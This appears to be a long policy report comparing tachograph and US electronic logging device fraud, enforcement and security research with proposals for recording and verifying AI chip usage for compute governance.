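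To isolate the effect of electronic transfer, researchers would have to compare operators that already had ELDs. They could compare inspections of the same device model in places with mobile coverage and in places without it, where inspectors often have to read the display instead. If inspectors found as many violations in both, electronic transfer would mainly be saving them time.

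## How have records been falsified, and did the transfer route matter?

Most known falsification happens before anyone transfers the record. Drivers and operators feed the recorder a false signal or log driving under another name, and US officials say that some ELD providers rewrite logs on request. An inspector gets the same false data whether they collect such a record by cable or over the internet. The route matters in fewer cases. A driver can block a radio signal, and outsiders can get into a connected recorder through its network connection.

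### British convictions in the 1990s

The classic breakdown of tachograph fraud comes from Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge who wrote *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998) and discussed the subject again in his textbook *Security Engineering*. The breakdown covers 1,060 convictions of British drivers and operators, all from when tachographs used paper charts.

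| Method | Share of convictions |
|---|---|
| Exploiting weak procedures, without tampering | About 70% |
| Interfering with the power supply, the sensor signal, cables or seals | About 20% |
| Tampering with the tachograph itself, usually by miscalibrating it | About 6% |
| Hiding an electronic device in the sensor cable | Under 1% |

Anderson gives an example of procedural fraud in which a firm has depots in Dundee and Southampton, about ten hours' drive apart. To send one truck each way every day, the firm legally needs four drivers. Some firms used two, who met halfway at Penrith, swapped trucks, put in new charts and drove home. Each driver filled two charts a day but showed an inspector only one. The charts he showed were accurate, but without the others he appeared to have driven half the distance and slept in Penrith every other night.

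Convictions show what the police could prove, which may differ from what drivers did. Anderson thought the hidden electronic devices were much more common than their share of convictions suggests. The driver used a key fob to make the device lower the recorded speed by 10%, by 20% or to zero. If the police caught him speeding but couldn't find the device, a sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar.

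Anderson also doubted that digital recorders would be better in every respect. Experienced inspectors could tell from the look of a paper trace that something was wrong, and he feared that a digital system would reduce this detail to a verdict of legal or illegal.

### False signals from the gearbox

The motion sensor of a digital tachograph encrypts its signal, so a device on the cable can no longer simply change the speed. Cheats responded by interfering with what the sensor measures. For example, a magnet can stop some older sensors from detecting that the shaft is turning. The sensor then encrypts a false reading, and the vehicle unit stores and later signs it.

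The European Commission tightened the rules for vehicles registered from October 2012, requiring sensors that withstand or detect magnetic fields and tachographs that compare the sensor's signal with a second source of motion data. In a smart tachograph, that source can be the satellite receiver. If the two don't match, the roadside signal includes a motion conflict warning.

To avoid the warning, the driver would have to falsify the satellite position as well. This is feasible with version 1, because the satellite signals it uses carry no proof of their origin. Version 2 checks a digital signature in the messages from Europe's Galileo satellites and stores an event if the check fails. A driver can still jam the receiver, but the unit also records an event if it has no position after three hours of driving, which makes the record look suspicious.

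This protection is missing from "transitional" version 2 units, which can't check the signatures. Even with a full version 2 unit, a valid signature shows only that a message originally came from a satellite. Someone with the right equipment could still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which shifts the calculated position.

The European Commission's latest enforcement figures can't show how well version 2 works, because they end in 2022, before its introduction.

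### Borrowed cards and invented drivers

The driver card makes the Penrith fraud harder because a driver who swaps trucks takes his card with him, and it records both halves of his day. He can still hide part of the day by using a second card, usually a colleague's, since the vehicle unit checks only that the card is genuine. Bulgarian inspectors were still finding drivers with other people's cards in 2026.

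The American version doesn't require a card, because drivers log in to an account. In 2022 a truck and a bus collided, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the truck driver had been fatigued. The ELD data showed two drivers taking turns, but investigators found no evidence that the second one existed. Lockridge (2025), in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*, summarises what they learned about his employer, Triton Logistics:

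1. The company told the driver to stop and call its hours-of-service department if he was about to run out of legal hours.
2. Staff there logged him out of the ELD and logged in a new, fictitious driver.
3. He carried on driving, and the ELD attributed the hours to the other account.

FMCSA reviewed the company after the crash and found other cases like it. The Triton case is much better documented than most of the fraud that US officials described in 2026, because the company is named and two federal agencies examined its records.

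The ELD recorded the movement of Triton's truck correctly. Triton falsified only the driver's name, much as drivers in Anderson's day passed off a hitchhiker as a relief driver. In Europe, Triton would have needed a real person willing to lend a driver card, which limits how many false drivers a firm can use.

The NTSB recommended that providers keep an audit log recording the date, time and editor of every driver login and of changes to licence numbers and the list of active drivers. An investigator could then see that someone in the office had created a "co-driver" minutes before he supposedly took the wheel. This would help against a dishonest operator, but a dishonest provider could falsify the audit log too.

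### Hours erased by the provider

On 12 November 2026, FMCSA removed 121 ELDs from its register, and providers withdrew another 12. The agency had already revoked 60 that year, according to Land Line. It said in a statement quoted by Land Line that it had targeted devices "used by fraudsters to cheat safety rules, bypass mandated rest periods" and undercut truckers' wages.

The US Department of Transportation, FMCSA's parent, described three cases, which Garner-Bunch, in *Cracking down on fraud*, reports as allegations:

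- Support staff at one provider deleted hours of driving and put rest periods in their place while the trucks were still moving.
- A provider uploaded false logs during a roadside inspection to hide that a driver had exceeded the limits.
- Logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, which the department took as a sign that someone had altered them to make trips look shorter.

The speeds in the third case result from understating the driving time. Suppose a truck covers 650 miles at 65 mph, which takes ten hours. The start and end points are hard to change because they have to match the delivery, so the forger shortens the time. If the log shows five hours, the driver appears to have six of his eleven legal hours left, but the truck appears to have averaged 130 mph.

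The department also released a video in which a driver phones for a "new shift" while FMCSA's administrator, Derek Barrs, sits next to him. Within seconds, the ELD resets and shows another 14 hours. The driver doesn't alter the record himself, and the call takes less effort than most of the tachograph frauds above.

The video is good evidence that at least one service would reset a driver's hours on request, although the department made it to promote its crackdown. The public has only the department's description of the three written cases, and the department didn't name the providers because its investigations were continuing. The department also claimed a direct link between illegal ELDs and fatal crashes. In Triton's case, falsified hours preceded a crash, but the operator's staff made the change.

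The revocations are weak evidence of fraud by any particular provider. FMCSA's formal reason for revoking all 121 devices was that they failed to meet the minimum technical requirements, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). The agency used the same wording when it removed four devices earlier. A device could fail those requirements because its provider sells fake rest periods or because its file transfer doesn't work, and FMCSA didn't say why each device failed.

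FMCSA returned one of the 121, the Forza ELD, to the register within a week, on 18 November, as FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026) also reports. It had reinstated another device, Field Warrior, in February. The rules allow reinstatement once a provider has corrected all the deficiencies, but the agency didn't explain why it removed Forza or what the provider corrected. The quick return suggests a fixable defect, or perhaps a mistake by the agency, though a provider accused of fraud could also have changed its software.

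Operators have until 12 January 2027 to replace the other 120. Garner-Bunch points out that in its announcement, the department also told inspectors to take drivers with revoked devices off the road from 24 November, without reconciling the two dates. In the meantime, these drivers are supposed to use paper logs or logging software. The crackdown on falsified electronic logs therefore puts some of them back on paper, which is easier to falsify, for up to two months.

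Inspectors may struggle to detect this kind of fraud at the roadside. Jeremy Disbrow of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, the association of enforcement agencies, said that tampered ELDs "usually look perfect" (quoted in Lockridge's article). He added that in many cases the provider also changes the shipping papers to match the log. An inspector therefore can't rely on the operator's documents to expose a false log. Records from a source that neither the operator nor the provider controls, such as a toll road or a weigh station, would be better evidence.

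### Why such devices were on the register

FMCSA relied on providers' own declarations and did not test the hardware or software before listing a device. European authorities require outside tests before a tachograph goes on sale, and further checks afterwards.

| | European tachograph | US ELD |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges a new model | Outside laboratories and a national authority | The provider; FMCSA reviews the application |
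| Attempts to break its security | A laboratory makes them, assuming a skilled attacker | Not required |
| Later checks on the model | The manufacturer must retest for weaknesses at least every two years | FMCSA can investigate and revoke it |
| Checks on each installed unit | An approved workshop looks for broken seals and manipulation devices at least every two years | No equivalent workshop inspection |

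The European tests are useful partly because the laboratory tries to break into the same unit that stores and signs the record. If an ELD's record sits on the provider's server, a laboratory could test the box in the cab thoroughly and still miss changes that staff make with ordinary administrative access.

Type approval does not prevent all fraud. Cheats used magnets to defeat the sensors of approved tachographs, and no laboratory test can stop a driver from borrowing someone else's card. But approval makes it much harder to sell falsified records on request, because a manufacturer has no routine way to rewrite records in a truck that has left the factory.

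Self-certification also made revocation less effective. Many ELDs are "white-label" products, meaning several companies sell the same hardware and software under different brand names. Zach Meiborg, a trucking company owner, told Lockridge that revoked providers copy their code and open a new company the following week. Mondaq (2026), which counts 79 removals between January 2025 and May 2026, also warns that removing one brand achieves little while others with the same software stay on the register.

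Joe Ohr of the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), a trade body that researches truck cybersecurity, says in Overdrive's *'White label' ELD cheater network uncovered in NMFTA research* that if one company is behind 50 brands and one of them allows cheating, FMCSA should revoke all 50. This would stop a provider from moving its customers to another of its brands. It could also punish a reseller who bought the same software in good faith and never offered to edit a log, so FMCSA would need to establish whether the cheating depends on the shared software or on one company's support staff.

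FMCSA tried to close the gap in December 2025 by overhauling how it vets devices. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) lists the change among its measures against illegal trucking. FMCSA now checks the provider's contact details, the technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compares each application with its lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices. It then approves the application, denies it, asks for more information or reviews it further. FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs* reports that, according to the agency, the old process had made it easier to register substandard devices or bring back revoked ones, so operators had to replace their devices repeatedly.

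This should catch a revoked provider who applies again with the same address and photographs. It is less likely to catch one who sets up a new company and puts the old software in a new case, because the agency still doesn't test the devices. Brandon Wiseman of Trucksafe called the agency's role procedural rather than technical. The mass revocation almost a year after the change doesn't show that the new vetting failed, since many of the devices may have been on the register for years.

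Canada requires approved third parties to verify ELDs, and Ohr says the country doesn't have the same problem with devices that return under new names. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents trucking companies, and the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance both want third-party certification in the United States, according to Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification*. Barrs has promised to end self-certification, but FMCSA has not yet said what would replace it.

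Certification before sale wouldn't be enough for a device that depends on a server, because a provider could submit compliant software for the test and offer to erase drivers' hours a month later. The ATA's plan, described in FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, therefore includes regular reviews after certification. It also proposes software that flags records with signs of fraud, such as impossible distances and out-of-sequence file numbers, for people to examine. This would have caught the records showing trucks travelling at 130 mph, but it could miss a more careful forger who kept the speed at 65 mph and invented a co-driver. The ATA also wants providers to have a verified presence in the United States, so that investigators have someone to hold accountable.

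### A way in for outsiders

Everyone described so far had a legitimate role in making the record, but security researchers have also studied what outsiders could do to an ELD. According to the NMFTA, the security firm IOActive examined three entry-level devices in 2017, all certified as compliant by their makers, and found that they followed almost no good security practices. For example, they shipped with debugging functions switched on and had no secure boot, which checks that a device's software is genuine before running it. Without that check, the device will keep running altered software, so an attacker who manages to install it can change what the device records.

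A system with more components has more places to attack. The FBI's *Electronic Logging Device Cybersecurity and Best Practices* (2020) advised trucking companies to ask suppliers about the security of the device, its communications link, the driver's screen and the cloud servers. An attacker with a cable can reach one truck at a time, but breaking into a server could give access to the logs of every truck that uses it.

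The consequences can go beyond false records, since an ELD connects to the truck's internal network. *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security* (Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily, 2024) identifies three critical weaknesses in commonly used ELDs. It shows that an attacker could wirelessly take control of a device, send arbitrary messages to the vehicle's systems, and load malicious software onto the device. It also demonstrates that this software could work as a worm, copying itself from one truck's ELD to the next.

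Neither half of the system need be dangerous on its own. FreightWaves' *Truck-to-truck worms introduced via ELDs could threaten major fleet disruption* quotes the researchers' explanation that a truck without an ELD has no wireless connection, and an ELD without a truck has nothing to command. The mandate brought the two together in vehicles whose internal networks had relied on being hard to reach. (This describes older and simpler trucks best, since many new ones have a wireless connection from the factory.)

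These demonstrations by researchers don't establish that criminals have falsified hours or stopped trucks in this way. A driver who wants more hours has easier options, as the video showed. The attacks are more useful to someone who wants to disrupt a fleet. *White-labeled and vulnerable* argues that self-certification leaves the industry open to both problems, because nobody outside the company checks whether the logs have been falsified or whether the device is secure.

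### Would collecting records by hand be safer?

The claim is plausible because a cable or USB stick gives an attacker fewer opportunities than an always-on network. But physical collection would have prevented only some of the frauds and attacks above.

| Falsification or attack | Would collection by hand prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Swapping trucks and showing half the charts | No |
| False signal from the motion sensor | No, though an officer at the truck may find the cause |
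| Borrowed card or invented co-driver | No |
| Provider erases driving time | Only if the truck holds an original that the provider can't change |
| Provider uploads a false log during an inspection | Only under the same condition |
| Covered antenna | Yes |
| Attack over a wireless link | Yes, if the recorder has no wireless link for any purpose |

Physical collection might not have prevented the false upload during an inspection, even though that case looks like the best argument for it. FMCSA lets a provider's server deliver the file, so the provider can replace it while the inspector waits. With a USB stick, the file has to come from the device in the cab, but the provider also writes that device's software. In the video, a phone call was enough to reset the driver's screen within seconds, and a provider that can do this could presumably change the stored log before the driver plugs in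 the stick.

Going back to the truck helps with a tachograph, because the cab holds an original record that the manufacturer can't edit remotely. The tachograph stores and signs the record in the cab, so the record is equally well protected if the operator later sends the file over a mobile network. If an ELD has no such original, an inspector who goes to the truck gets a second copy from the same provider.

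An officer who visits the truck can also look for a device in the cable, check whether the driver is the person named on the card, and see whether the alleged co-driver is in the passenger seat. The last check would probably have exposed the false co-driver claim in the Triton case. The officer can make all these checks without collecting the data by hand.

A "local" device can also be less isolated than the name suggests. US rules require local ELDs to support Bluetooth, and Jepson and colleagues attacked devices over a wireless link. A local device may therefore be open to an attacker in the next lane even without a permanent internet connection. USB carries a smaller risk of the same kind, because an inspector plugs one stick into many trucks. FMCSA's inspectors use encrypted sticks, which protect the data if a stick is lost, but encryption alone doesn't stop an infected recorder from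 writing a harmful file to an unlocked stick.

Remote collection could make some fraud harder. Disbrow described fleets that have their drivers' hours erased every night. Suppose a truck sent a signed copy of its log to the authorities at 18:00 each day, and the provider erased four hours of driving at 02:00. The next copy would not match the previous evening's. If the authorities instead collected the log once, by hand, three months later, they would see only the altered version. Daily copies wouldn't expose an invented co-driver, whose hours are false from the start, and they would give the government far more data about law-abiding drivers. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires daily copies, so an American provider may have had a week to change a log by the time an inspector asks for it.

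## How would usage records be collected from AI chips?

Researchers have proposed several ways of collecting usage logs from AI chips, but none is ready for large-scale use. In most proposals, the operator keeps the detailed record, and inspectors get only a short fingerprint of it or a certificate that the operator followed the rules. NVIDIA already offers software that sends data about its chips' condition and location to the company's servers, but the data reveals little about what customers use the chips for.

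### Why governments might want the records

AI developers train their most capable models on thousands of specialised chips at once, so some laws use the amount of computation as a rough measure of risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to check them.

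Rival states would trust each other's figures even less. Satellite images can show that a country has built a data centre, but not what the chips inside are computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, with only the code and data differing. States have little reason to limit themselves if they can't detect each other's cheating, which is why *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) treats verification as a condition for many agreements.

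### What a log could contain

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list the main measurements available from an AI chip. With a clock and a way to identify each chip, they could produce a log like this:

| Entry | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | How much computing the chip did | Whether it trained a model or simulated the climate |
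| Time | When the chip was working | What it was working on |
| Chip identity | Which chip produced the record | Who was using the chip |
| Connections to other chips | Which chips worked together | What they computed |
| Instructions sent to the chip | What kind of calculation it did | What the data meant |
| Fingerprint of model weights | Whether a model the operator shows later is the one that was on the chip | Everything else about the model |
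| Power use | Whether the other entries are plausible | The purpose of the work |

The connections matter because no single chip in a large training run comes near a legal limit. An inspector has to add up the work of all the chips that contributed to a model, without counting any work twice. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip's monitor keep a separate tally for every chip whose work may have influenced its data. Suppose chip A has done 100 operations and sends its result to chip B, which has done 50. B's monitor records 100 for A and 50 for B. If B then sends a result back, A's monitor adds B's 50 but doesn't count A's 100 again, so the total is 150. An operator could still try to disguise one run as many smaller ones. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model, could have passed as 58 smaller jobs.

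A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are often a developer's most valuable secret. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the weights. It doesn't reveal them, but if the operator later shows an inspector different weights, the codes won't match.

### Snapshots and random inspections

Shavit's scheme uses these fingerprints to connect a chip to the training run it took part in:

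1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator stores the copy. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in fake weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware computes a fingerprint of the copy. It either stores the fingerprint on the chip, where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. A chip that uses the server can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.
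3. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of everything the operator owns. They visit the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site, with sensitive parts such as storage drives removed first.
5. They check each chip's serial number, read any fingerprints stored on it and look for signs of tampering.
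6. The operator identifies the transcript behind each fingerprint. The two sides then test together whether that training run would really have produced those weights, using a method that keeps the data secret from the inspectors.

Shavit would prefer chips to report remotely, which he thinks might deter most operators. He adds inspections because security researchers doubt that current chips can protect their records from a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access. Inspectors would therefore have to visit even if every fingerprint had arrived over the network, much as an officer has to look behind a truck's dashboard for a manipulation device.

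The scheme has gaps, which Shavit presents as open research problems. The firmware can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the operator had agreed to include. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The last step also needs a test that reliably catches fake transcripts without repeating the whole training run, which would take as much computing as the original.

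### Checking the rules inside the hardware

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes automating most of the inspector's work in hardware. The design, abbreviated flexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could block any that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

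With such a processor, the regulator might not need a log, because the processor could sign a certificate that a run had stayed within the limit. The operator could then send the certificate to the regulator by any route. Petrie and colleagues rule out "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review, so the design should also work in a data centre with no outside connection.

Most of the information would travel towards the chip. New rules would arrive as firmware updates, which a minimum number of authorised parties, such as governments, would have to sign. The processor could stop the chip if the operator did not install an update every three months, for example. That would give the authorities considerable power over the owner, so Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent fallback to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum number of connected chips.

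Petrie and Aarne also describe simpler arrangements that do use logs. An operator could give auditors its full logs, but this would expose trade secrets and take up a lot of skilled engineers' time. Alternatively, the logs could stay in the data centre, and investigators could read them only after an incident, as they do with an aircraft's flight recorder. This would protect secrets well but miss any violation that caused no visible incident. As a compromise, regulators could get access after a fixed delay, when the contents had become less sensitive.

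### Licences and a neutral data centre

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the options in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They describe hardware that could produce verifiable reports on the amount of computation, the connections between chips and the chips' location. The reports could go to governments, outside auditors or others, and the review doesn't specify a single collector or route.

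It also covers offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that authorities could refuse to renew a licence until auditors had received evidence of how the operator had used the chip. An operator that withheld its records would then lose the use of its chips, without anyone having to visit.

Harack and colleagues consider how states could check each other's computing without revealing their own secrets. Hardware in each state's data centres would produce fingerprints of the code and data. The operator would later send the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that the states had built and secured together. Computers there would check whether the originals matched the fingerprints and whether the work had followed the rules. The other state would learn the result but not see the data.

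The fingerprints could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices in the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues estimate that equipment outside the chip could take as little as several months to develop and install, whereas a new feature inside the chip would need years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. They say the cost and difficulty of using the network devices at full scale are still unknown. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

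| Proposal | Who stores the detailed record | What the inspecting side receives | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Operator | Fingerprints, then evidence of how the training went | Read from sampled chips or uploaded, with inspections in both cases |
| Petrie and colleagues | Nobody has to | Signed certificate | Operator's choice |
| Petrie and Aarne, flight-recorder option | Operator | Full log, after an incident | Access to the stored log |
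| O'Gara and colleagues | Not specified | Reports on computation, connections and location | Not specified |
| Harack and colleagues | Operator | Result of the test | Encrypted data sent to a neutral data centre |

### How ready is the technology?

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. These are some of the ones that concern record-keeping and inspection:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
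| Currently deployable | Cloud providers' billing records; rough power monitoring; physical inspection |
| Near-term | Location checks by software; register of chips; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; proof of training; flexHEG |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

"Requires R&D" means a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a way to count operations on the chip, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

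Counting is not the main obstacle, because NVIDIA's H100 chip already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and data traffic. NVIDIA built these counters for debugging, however, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a log if the operator wants to cheat. They may be good enough for a national regulator that deals with cooperative cloud providers.

An early flexHEG prototype measures power use. The prototype doesn't conflict with Ansari's rating, because a power reading is only an indirect measure of computation, and Petrie and colleagues say their prototype isn't meant to meet all the security requirements.

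The tools that work today get their data from the operator or the building. Cloud providers already record how many hours customers use their chips, which types they use and how the chips are connected, because they need this for billing and running the service. In one set of tests, software used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Billing records also don't cover companies that own their chips, and no single provider can see all of a job that a customer splits between several.

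Location checks are more developed than usage logs. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

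### What NVIDIA offers now

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software for monitoring a data centre's chips. The service, called Fleet Intelligence, was generally available by May 2026 and free to customers with Hopper, Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A small program on the customer's servers continuously sends measurements to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA says the service is for inventory, health checks and confirming the chips' integrity, which are narrower purposes than recording the models that customers train.

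The software can also show which country a chip is in, and NVIDIA says it contains no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Software Service Tracks GPU Location*. Customers install the software themselves, which limits its value against smuggling because a smuggler has no reason to opt in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* made this point when the service was still entirely optional.

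That changed for some customers at the end of November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the software can track the chips' location for US government audits. As with many American truck logs, the data goes to the device's provider, so officials depend on a private company for access.

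### What the law requires

The US Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a congressional press release, describes location verification as a requirement. But according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the committee's version didn't require companies to install tracking technology and accepted some of their existing security practices.

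The text supports the second account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes periodic on-site audits among the permitted mechanisms. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a suitable mechanism for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. Congress would therefore let the department choose between remote and physical checks. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company that knew the date could move its chips before the audit.

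The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nothing was in writing, and the company didn't respond to questions about his account. NVIDIA's decision to require tracking software at neoclouds is better evidence that it considers at least country-level tracking practical.

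According to Eastland, the bill had cleared the negotiations over the annual defence package by early December 2026, but Congress still had to pass the package. If passed, the law would cover where chips are, not what they compute. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill that gap, because it relies on developers' own figures.

Another American measure may increase demand for usage records. In November 2026, the Commerce Department took a first step towards stopping Chinese companies from using large groups of advanced chips in other countries. Officials couldn't enforce such a rule by checking where chips are, because a banned customer could use a chip over the internet while it stays in its permitted location. They would at least need to know who rented the chips and when.

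### Continuous upload or on-site retrieval?

Continuous upload could give early warning. An inspector who reads a log every few months may discover a forbidden training run only after it has finished, whereas a regulator with daily figures could step in as the total approached the limit. To help inspectors catch long runs before they finish, Shavit proposes setting the alarm at a fraction of the limit and sampling chips throughout the year. A flexHEG processor could stop the run without any upload, but nobody can buy one yet. Until then, upload has the advantage if someone examines the data promptly and has the authority to act.

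Uploading would also reduce the need for inspection visits, which take a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring. However, even complete data from known chips wouldn't reveal chips that the operator has hidden, so inspectors would still have to count the chips and examine some of them. They could visit less often and concentrate on sites with suspicious figures.

The main argument for on-site retrieval is confidentiality. Detailed logs could expose a company's training methods, and even a count of operations would show a competitor when the company was training a model and on what scale. Governments have the same worry about military and intelligence work. But a chip can immediately upload only a fingerprint of the log while the operator keeps the log itself. The fingerprint also prevents the operator from replacing the record before inspectors arrive, though the timing of uploads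 may still reveal when the chips were busy. A visit isn't necessarily more discreet, since inspectors may see equipment and procedures unrelated to the log. Shavit offers the neutral inspection site partly for operators who don't want inspectors in their buildings.

On-site retrieval also gives attackers fewer ways in. A reporting channel from every chip could be used to steal model weights or disrupt the data centre, and a server holding every operator's logs would be an attractive target. A narrow reporting channel adds relatively little risk to a commercial cloud provider's data centre, which already has to be online to serve customers, but it would remove the main protection of a military data centre with no outside connection. Shavit's option of storing fingerprints on the chip suits such a site, but the inspectors and their equipment then become the security risk, and the operator has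 to decide which people and equipment to admit.

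## Which lessons from trucks carry over to AI chips?

Most of the methods that make truck records trustworthy should also work for AI chips. The most useful are a short signal that inspectors can use to decide where to look and a full record signed by the device. These methods work better when a government checks companies in its own country than when rival states check each other, because a state that wants to cheat may also control the body that approves the devices.

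Writers on AI governance have mostly taken their precedents from fields other than trucking. Shavit compares chip inspections with nuclear inspections and financial audits. The forum post *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* lists cars, along with firearms and real estate, as property whose ownership governments register. *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* mentions the test rigs that simulate road resistance, which gave American regulators repeatable measurements of fuel efficiency. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, where 60 devices copy and timestamp network traffic. Tachographs and ELDs seem to be absent from this literature. The comparison between truck recorders and AI chips therefore rests on reasoning from how the two technologies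 work, and specialists have yet to test it.

| Feature of truck recorders | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Small signal that only selects targets | Yes | A short measurement from a chip is as ambiguous as a tachograph's warning |
| Full record signed by the device | Yes, with an outside check | The owner has years of undisturbed access to the chip |
| Retrieval intervals set by storage | Only as an upper limit | A large training run can finish long before the storage is full |
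| Silence treated as a violation | Yes, more strictly | Inspectors know when each chip should report |
| Limits on use and retention | Yes, with different rules | The secrets belong mainly to companies, and inspectors need some data for longer |
| Choice of transfer routes | Yes, for signed records | A signature protects against alteration on any route, but not against spying |
| Independent approval | Within one country | Rival states may have no approver that both trust |

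### A short signal, then the full record

Officers use the roadside signal to choose a truck and the full record to prove an offence. Chip inspectors would also need a signal for choosing which chips to inspect and a full record for proving a violation, because a few numbers from a chip rarely show what it was doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

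A count of operations is just as ambiguous. Shavit assumes that an NVIDIA H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 28 hours. A busy site of that size could pass the threshold every day or two by answering customers' questions, without training anything. Cankaya argues that such totals can't expose a determined cheat. That is a good reason not to rely on a small signal alone, but inspectors could still use one to decide which records to open.

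Several proposals would provide such a signal. O'Gara and colleagues suggest classifying workloads, for example as AI or non-AI, to target monitoring. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* would start with the counters in current chips and add cryptographic proofs and outside sensors later. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, favours a location check that is accurate to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

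The ban on automatic fines should carry over too. If 100,000 chips each send one message a minute, an authority receives 144 million messages a day. Even if only one in a million contains a false warning, the authority receives 144 false warnings a day.

Signing the full record at its source would work for chips as it does for tachographs. In both cases, the device may have measured wrongly, or the operator may withhold part of the record.

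A tachograph guards against false measurements by comparing its motion sensor's data with a second source. For chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes outside sensors that log power use, and devices approved by both sides that record a random sample of the traffic between chips or servers. If a chip's log shows it was idle while the outside sensor recorded full power use, either the log or the sensor reading is wrong. The chip could also number its log entries so that gaps in the numbering reveal missing entries, much as an odometer reveals kilometres missing from a truck's file.

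The chip's owner can also attack the chip itself in private, so Shavit wants inspectors to visit. He expects most of these attacks to cause physical damage that an inspector would almost certainly notice, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

### Intervals and missing reports

European download intervals ensure that operators copy a record before new data overwrites it. For chips, the time until data is overwritten would set only the longest acceptable interval. Real training takes longer than the 28 hours calculated above, because chips don't always run at full speed, but a forbidden run on all 100,000 chips would still take days rather than months. The inspector therefore needs some information within hours, even if the full log can wait.

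Driver cards have little memory for events. If an AI chip had the same limit, its operator could trigger harmless warnings until they overwrote a serious one. The chip should therefore send out each warning promptly or store serious ones in a separate memory.

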